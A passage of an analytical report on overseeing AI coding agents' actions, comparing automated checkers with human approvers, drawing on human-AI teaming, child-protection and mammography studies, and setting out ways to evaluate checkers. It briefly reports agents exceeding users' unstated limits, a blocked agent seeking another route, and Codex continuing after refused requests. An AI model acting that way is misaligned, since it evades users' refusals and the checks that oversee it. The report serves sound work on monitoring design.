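| Either may block | Whichever one blocks | The user also reviews everything the checker allows |
| Both must agree to block | Neither can block alone | The user can lift any of the checker's blocks |
| The machine settles clear cases and passes on unclear ones | The machine on clear cases, the person on the rest | A model approves routine commands and asks about the others |

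When a formula chooses which actions to escalate and a person decides whether to allow them, the scheme stops an action only if the formula flags it and the person refuses it. It therefore stops the same actions as a scheme that blocks only when both agree.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They compared results across different kinds of task using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a fairly large effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.39.

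The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose among fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better when the task was to create something (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

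One research team used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate in both tasks described below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the evidence is mostly about scores used as advice. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

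These experiments mostly used older AI, and the loss may not have been stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023. However, the loss reappeared in newer studies collected in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. They did better where people and the AI divided the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

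Combining people with an AI can help even when the AI is the stronger of the two. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone answered 71% of problems correctly, more than the average person did, and people working with it did better still. The paper attributes this to people drawing information out of the model and checking its answers for errors. An approver answering a yes-or-no prompt has little opportunity to do either.

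Anthropic's test of 1,053 people had both features associated with losses, since the task was a choice between two options and the checker was far better at it than the people were. But a person could well be better than the checker at judging whether an action is out of scope, because the user may be the only one who knows the limits of the request.

### Choosing which families to investigate

Among the field settings where researchers have randomized access to a score, child protection is the most similar to escalating AI agent actions. Agencies receive far more reports than they can investigate, so their main decision is which ones deserve a closer look.

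Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A logistic regression calculated the score from several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection.

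Children in households whose scores the teams could see later had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. The true reduction could plausibly be between 6% and 51%. The teams achieved this without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores, by making better choices that the score itself didn't determine.

The workers had heard the current allegation, which the score left out. In one example from their training, a child has no history with the agency and so would get a low score, but the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, and state law requires an investigation. In another, a family has a long history and a high score, but what the caller describes doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse.

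The score also seems to have changed how the workers used what they knew. They could already look up nearly everything that went into it, but that took effort. When they had a summary of the history, they more often mentioned in their notes how the present situation differed from the past, and who had custody. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained words like "unclear".

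The law prevented Grimon and Mills from letting the algorithm decide alone, so they simulated it. The simulated algorithm investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, about the same share as the workers did. Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping a child whom only the workers had investigated would have done no harm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation. Even though these assumptions favored the algorithm, workers who had the score did slightly better than it did at realistic values of that benefit, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

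That is better than most of the bail judges did, most likely because the social workers had important information from the phone call that the formula lacked. The trial doesn't show that social workers are good at weighing a family's history, and a formula that also used the content of the call might have done better than both. The social workers also made their decisions as a team. Everyone had to agree, and a quarter of the discussions lasted 15 minutes or more.

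A second trial also favoured giving people a score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The score seems to have worked by directing help to high-scoring children, which it hadn't done in Colorado. The trial compared supervisors with and without the score, so it can't show whether supervisors who saw the score did better than the score alone would have.

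In a third county, the score made much less difference. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares screening decisions made in the morning, when teams could see the score, with those made in the afternoon, when a technical limitation hid it. Across about 130,000 observations, the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports but not of riskier ones, and its influence faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado score, so this finding does not come from an opponent of such tools. Advice improves decisions only while people keep using it, and an approver who sees a risk score on hundreds of prompts may stop reading it within a week.

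### Breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial tested using an AI system to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The system scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

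*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to the new scheme or to ordinary double reading. The miss rate was 19.5% with the AI and 26.2% without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the scheme detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

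The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 82 with the AI and 93 without it. The 12% fall in AusDoc's headline is the trial's best estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that the rate with the AI was not more than 20% higher than without it, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

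The combined scheme in MASAI achieved an excellent result, with fewer misses, no additional false alarms and much less work. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that people can safely ignore whatever a machine scores as low risk. The equivalent for agents would be to send every action to a competent reviewer, perhaps a checker, and the riskiest actions to a second reviewer as well. The trial also had no group in which the AI read scans alone, and its results can't separate the benefit of the triage from that of the marks on the images.

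### What the 1,053 testers imply for each combination

Anthropic's experiment recorded how the person and the checker each responded to the same dangerous command, so its results show what two of the combinations would have stopped.

| Who decides | Commands stopped, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Checker alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either may block | 943 | 89.6% |
| Checker flags, person rules | 137 | 13.0% |

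If either the checker or a person may block a command, the scheme stops the 937 dangerous commands that the checker blocked and the 6 that only a person refused. That gain is tiny for the effort. Six of the 1,053 dangerous commands is about one in 175, so if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to review about 175,000 actions to stop one more dangerous one. At five seconds each, that takes about 240 hours. If they also refused 3% of the harmless actions, as Claude Code's users do with permission prompts, that would cause about 5,000 interruptions.

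If the checker flags commands and an equally inattentive person decides which to stop, the scheme stops only the 137 commands that both caught. This is slightly worse than having no checker, because the person never sees the 6 commands that the checker missed.

A person who rules on the checker's flags can improve the results only by releasing false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on costs. At the error rates from Anthropic's March tests, and if one action in 1,000 is harmful, the checker would flag about 483 of every 100,000 actions, 83 of them harmful. A reviewer as good as the volunteers who had the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would release about 343 of the 400 harmless actions, but also about 20 of the 83 harmful ones. Even if the reviewer's time were free, this would be an improvement only where a harmful action costs less than about 17 times as much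 as a needless block. If a needless block costs $20, the limit is about $340. A messy folder might cost less than that to fix, but damage to a production database would almost certainly cost more.

The table would look different for commands that are dangerous only because they exceed what the user wanted. On tasks with unstated limits, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions. If users recognized half of the actions it approved, letting either the checker or the user block an action would raise the share stopped from 46% to 73%. Nobody has measured how many users would recognize, but adding a person could help far more here than with plainly dangerous commands.

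### Does a flag make people more alert?

The figure of 137 is based on the assumption that people refuse flagged commands no more often than the testers refused unmarked ones. This may be too pessimistic, because a flag gives people a reason to look harder. Harmful actions are also much more common among flagged actions than among ordinary ones, which should reduce the misses that happen because harmful actions are rare.

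The limited evidence shows little increase in alertness. In Yan's experiment, overreach made up 70% of the actions people saw after model triage, compared with 39% for the group that ruled on every action, yet the triage group blocked no more of it. But overreach was common in both groups, so the experiment can't show what would happen if triage raised the share of harmful actions from one in 1,000 to one in six.

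*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested real-time warnings about risks in AI conversations, such as overconfident or invented answers. Participants said they checked consequential or doubtful claims more often, but most recorded interactions continued with no explicit response to the warning, and direct scrutiny didn't increase significantly. Participants still rated 80% of the overconfidence warnings as helpful. A team that judged its flags by user approval could easily overestimate how much the flags help.

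A flag can also make people defer to it instead of staying alert. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI output with the help of an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

If reviewers always obeyed the checker, the number of dangerous commands stopped would rise from 137 towards 937, but they would also block every harmless command it flagged and would add nothing except delay. A reviewer is useful only if they block the commands that were flagged correctly and release the ones flagged by mistake, and to do that they need to see evidence, not just the checker's verdict.

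### Different errors

Two judges can correct each other only if they tend to be wrong about different cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that there must also be some way to exploit the difference, since knowing that one of two judges is right doesn't help if you don't know which.

Medical diagnosis seems to meet both requirements. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the diagnoses of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because doctors and models made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out. No single person had the final say. The best results came from combining several people with several models, which is practical for a difficult diagnosis but not for every tool call.

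In Anthropic's experiment, the commands that the checker missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. People refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6.

Having an automated checker pass unclear cases to a person is another way to take advantage of their different errors, provided the checker can identify those cases. Suppose that 90% of actions are clear, and that the checker is right on 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the unclear ones, while a person is right on 80% of both. The checker alone is right 91.5% of the time. If it passes the unclear cases to the person, the combination is right 93.5% of the time. If it can't identify them and passes on a random tenth of all actions instead, accuracy is about 90.4%, which is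 lower than the checker achieves alone.

Jain and colleagues found that using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's was more accurate than either alone. Confidence was much less useful in Yan's prototype, where the model rarely reported low confidence. An organization that wants a checker to escalate its low-confidence cases should first test whether the checker is less accurate on them.

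### Different information and answerable questions

For agents, people can probably help most by adding information, as the social workers did with the current allegation. A user can do this before the checker evaluates an action, by stating the limits of the request. In Yang and colleagues' tests, stating limits reduced both kinds of error, which a final review by an inattentive person could not do.

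The question the person has to answer also matters. To answer "Allow this command?", the approver must work out what the command does, recall what they asked for, and compare the two. The best of Hossain and colleagues' prompts gave volunteers most of the information needed for that comparison. It quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact file and recipient, and stated the combined effect, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". It gave no verdict, so the volunteers still had to judge, and they could open the records behind each statement. They answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57% for those who saw only a short description.

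When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with this prompt, the same number as with a plain log of events. A single sentence may not be enough to explain how the contents of a forbidden file passed through three harmless-looking files.

People seem readier to question an agent's plans than its commands, so a well-designed escalation would ask about the user's goal, and ask rarely.

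Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a tool that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine actions, about 90% of the total, and the tool sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. For an agent that proposes 200 actions a day, this would leave about 20 for a person to read, few enough to spend half a minute on each. The engineer shelved the tool when auto mode came out, and Vorwerck gives no figures on what the tool caught or missed. The engineer still turns auto mode off when Claude comments on a colleague's code on his behalf, and reads each comment before it goes out.

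## How can an organization find out which method works better for its own agents?

An organization's own logs lack many of the outcomes needed for a fair comparison. Nobody learns whether a blocked action would have done harm, because it never runs, and harm from an allowed action may go unnoticed. The decisions being studied determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper that uses bail as an example.

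D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a small lender. The lender could use repayment records to check whether a program was right to refuse loans that a loan officer had approved. It could not check whether the program was right to approve loans that the officer had refused, because those loans were never made and so had no repayment records.

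### Why the current method looks better than it is

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The approver denies 34 actions, including 4 of the harmful ones. Colleagues later discover 2 of the 6 harmful actions that got through. If the company counts every denied or discovered action as harmful, the approver would appear to have missed 2 of 36 harmful actions, or 6%, when the true miss rate is 6 of 10, or 60%.

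Suppose a new checker flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and nothing else. Scored against the same record, it catches only 6 of 36 and appears to miss 83%. The other 3 harmful actions it flags count as false alarms because nobody knows they were harmful. The better method looks far worse because most of the answers in the record came from the approver's decisions.

### Random assignment

This problem was extreme in the bail study. Angelova and colleagues first tried assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have misbehaved. Under this range of assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

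They narrowed this down by relying on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. If a judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to the rate for all defendants below that score, including the ones whom stricter judges detained. Where no judge was lenient enough, the researchers measured how misconduct changed with judges' release rates and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

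A company could randomly assign sessions to approvers or checkers that differ in strictness, then investigate what the allowed actions did. It should assign whole sessions, because blocking one action changes what the agent tries next. It could also let a few randomly chosen flagged actions run if they are easy to undo, such as edits to files under version control, but it should run a suspected database deletion only in a disposable copy.

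Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that random assignment can reveal the difference between two methods even when the error rate of each stays unknown. Suppose checkers A and B each rule on 100,000 actions from randomly assigned sessions. Each group contains about the same number of harmful actions, *H*, which nobody knows. A blocks 500 actions and lets through 20 harmful ones, while B blocks 430 and lets through 35. The number of harmless actions each has blocked is

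A: 500 − (*H* − 20) = 520 − *H*

B: 430 − (*H* − 35) = 465 − *H*

Subtracting one from the other removes *H* and shows that A stops about 15 more harmful actions than B but also wrongly blocks about 55 more harmless ones. The company still has to find the harmful actions that got through, but it doesn't need to know what the blocked actions would have done.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where they had randomized whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the score's recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, for both missed court dates and new violent crime.

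This seems to contradict the finding that most judges did worse than an algorithm. The threshold may explain part of the difference, since the Dane County recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and raised more false alarms, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at equal release rates. The studies also involved different people and different scores. A company that relied on only one of them could easily choose the wrong method for its own agents.

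### Past approvals as labels

Approvers' past decisions may not always be the correct answers, because some may only reflect fatigue. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explores training a model on users' permission decisions to predict whether they would grant a new request. That makes sense for predicting what users will decide, but not necessarily for judging whether their decisions are right.

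Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. If Anthropic's experiment had used its testers' answers as the answer key, it would have counted 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as safe and 800 of the checker's correct blocks as false alarms. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a quarter of respondents said they paid limited attention to permissions or that their attention had declined. One developer told the researchers about having "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests.

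Uber uses a more careful procedure for a model that screens users' requests to Uber's agents and the agents' replies, but not their tool calls (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, *Persona Guardrail*, 2026). A stronger model judges real interactions without seeing the screening model's decisions. Independent adjudication then settles the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Checking some agreements is worthwhile because both models can make the same mistake.

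### How little a few cases reveal

Even perfect labels leave a company with very few harmful actions to learn from. The range of 9% to 30% given earlier for the checker's miss rate in Anthropic's March tests, based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, is a 95% interval. The method behind such an interval captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a miss rate *p* observed in *n* cases, one standard version is

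(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a second checker missed 5 of another 52 cases, its interval would be about 4% to 21%, so the organization could not tell from these results which checker was better. With ten times as many cases and the same 17% miss rate, the first checker's interval would narrow to about 14% to 21%.

When a test finds no misses, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true miss rate. If that rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* harmful actions is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, so a company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Finding no misses in 52 harmful actions would still allow a miss rate of almost 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 harmful actions with no misses. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a company would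 have to collect about 300,000 actions to find that many.

A test needs enough harmful actions to measure miss rates, however many runs it includes. In 384 reruns by Yang and colleagues with the user's limits stated, the agents took no out-of-scope actions, so the reruns could not measure the checkers' miss rates.

### Running both methods on the same actions

A company can start by running the candidate method alongside the current one. The candidate records a verdict on every action but blocks nothing. Uber does this with new policies on a sample of its traffic, and *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a similar practice for new controls on a company's AI services.

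The people involved shouldn't see the candidate's verdicts either, or they may start to follow them. In a hospital evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's output, partly for this reason.

Next, careful reviewers judge the flagged actions and a random sample of the unflagged ones, without knowing which method flagged which action. They should see the whole session, have enough time, and ask the user when only the user knows what the request covered. This is easier than in the bail studies, because reviewers can judge a recorded action without anyone running it. The results might look like this invented example, based on 100,000 actions.

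| Flagged by | Actions | Reviewed | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 200 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Current rule only | 300 | 300 | 3 | 297 |
| Candidate only | 150 | 150 | 12 | 138 |
| Neither | 99,350 | 2,000 | 1 | 1,999 |

At two minutes each, the 2,650 reviews would take about 88 hours. The single harmful action in the last row represents about 50 harmful actions in all the unflagged traffic, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 280. The current rule's miss rate could therefore be between 23% and 87%. Sampling more heavily from risky kinds of action, such as deletions, would narrow that range, as long as the company weights each sampled action by the number of actions it represents.

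The comparison between the methods is much firmer than either miss rate. Whatever the number that both missed, the candidate caught 12 harmful actions that the current rule didn't, and the current rule caught 3 that the candidate didn't. McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. If the methods were equally good at catching harmful actions, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that 15 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3, in either direction, is

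2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%

So the candidate is probably better at catching harmful actions. But the calculation treats the disagreements as independent. If 10 of the 12 came from one runaway session, the evidence would be much weaker. A language-model checker should also judge each action several times, because its verdicts on the same action vary.

### Planting test actions

Planting test actions is a faster way to collect harmful cases. The company inserts proposals that would be harmful if they ran, gives the same proposals to both methods, and makes sure the program never carries them out, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The company should report these results separately from those for real actions, because they depend on what kinds of harm somebody thought to plant.

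An organization should also hide some of the planted actions from whoever tunes the checker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of synthetic attacks to learn from and withheld another. On the withheld set, the improved checker caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The second figure is small, so the changes probably did little to weaken the checker against attacks it already handled.

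### Reporting both kinds of error

Planted attacks measure only misses, which a method can reduce simply by blocking more. In the invented silent run, the candidate missed fewer attacks and also raised fewer false alarms, 298 against 457. By contrast, Pal and colleagues found that on Uber's benchmark, adding a list of forbidden requests to a list of allowed ones cut the miss rate from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised the false-alarm rate from 3.6% to 8.2%.

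If those rates held for 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, the extra list would stop about 3 more harmful actions and block about 4,600 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the weight the company has already assigned to each kind of error.

Silent running can't show how an agent reacts to being blocked. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a test mode that logs forbidden tool calls without stopping them and gives the model no sign of being monitored. The model therefore behaves as it normally would, but a blocked agent may look for another way to do the task. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and carried on with the work, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

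Before switching fully to a new method, a company should let it block actions in a random share of sessions. It should then compare those sessions with the rest, looking at what has changed by the end of each session as well as the individual verdicts.

### Scoring overrides

The company should score overrides that add a review separately from those that waive one, since an approver may be good at adding reviews and bad at waiving them. Added reviews are easier to score because someone has looked at the action. The company can calculate the share of these actions that were harmful and compare it with the break-even rate, which was 1 in 9,000 in the earlier cost example. Waived actions ran without a review, so someone has to audit a random sample of them afterwards.

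A fair test compares the approver's waivers with the same number chosen by the formula, as the bail study did with releases. Suppose a formula flags 200 actions, 40 of them harmful, and an approver waives review for 50. An audit finds that 4 of those 50 were harmful. Waiving 50 at random would have let through about 10 harmful actions, so the approver has some skill. But if only 2 of the 50 flagged actions with the lowest risk scores were harmful, raising the formula's threshold to exclude those 50 would have saved the same number of reviews and let through half as many harmful actions.

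The company should also keep a score for each approver, because a team's average can hide large differences. But even if an audit of 30 of one approver's waivers finds nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful waivers could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. Early scores are useful for deciding whose waivers to audit more often, but they are too uncertain to use for deciding who may waive reviews.

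### Testing again when the agent changes

A new agent model may propose different actions, so the old results may not apply to it. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Qwen Code and Codex the same 128 tasks with unstated limits. Out-of-scope changes occurred in 13 tasks under Claude Code, 24 under Qwen Code and 54 under Codex. The checkers also differed, but a company that replaces its agent model may see a similar shift even if it keeps the same checker.

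When the checker or its instructions change, an organization can first test the new version on a saved set of labelled actions, which takes little effort. Uber keeps one set of clear cases, one of attacks and difficult cases, and one drawn from production traffic, and a new policy has to meet set standards on all three. But saved actions contain the old agent's mistakes, so a new agent model also requires another silent run and audit.

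A change in the share of flagged actions is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure errors. If flags fall by half after an upgrade, the new agent may be proposing fewer harmful actions, or it may be proposing them in forms the rule misses. To find out which, someone has to review a sample of the unflagged actions.
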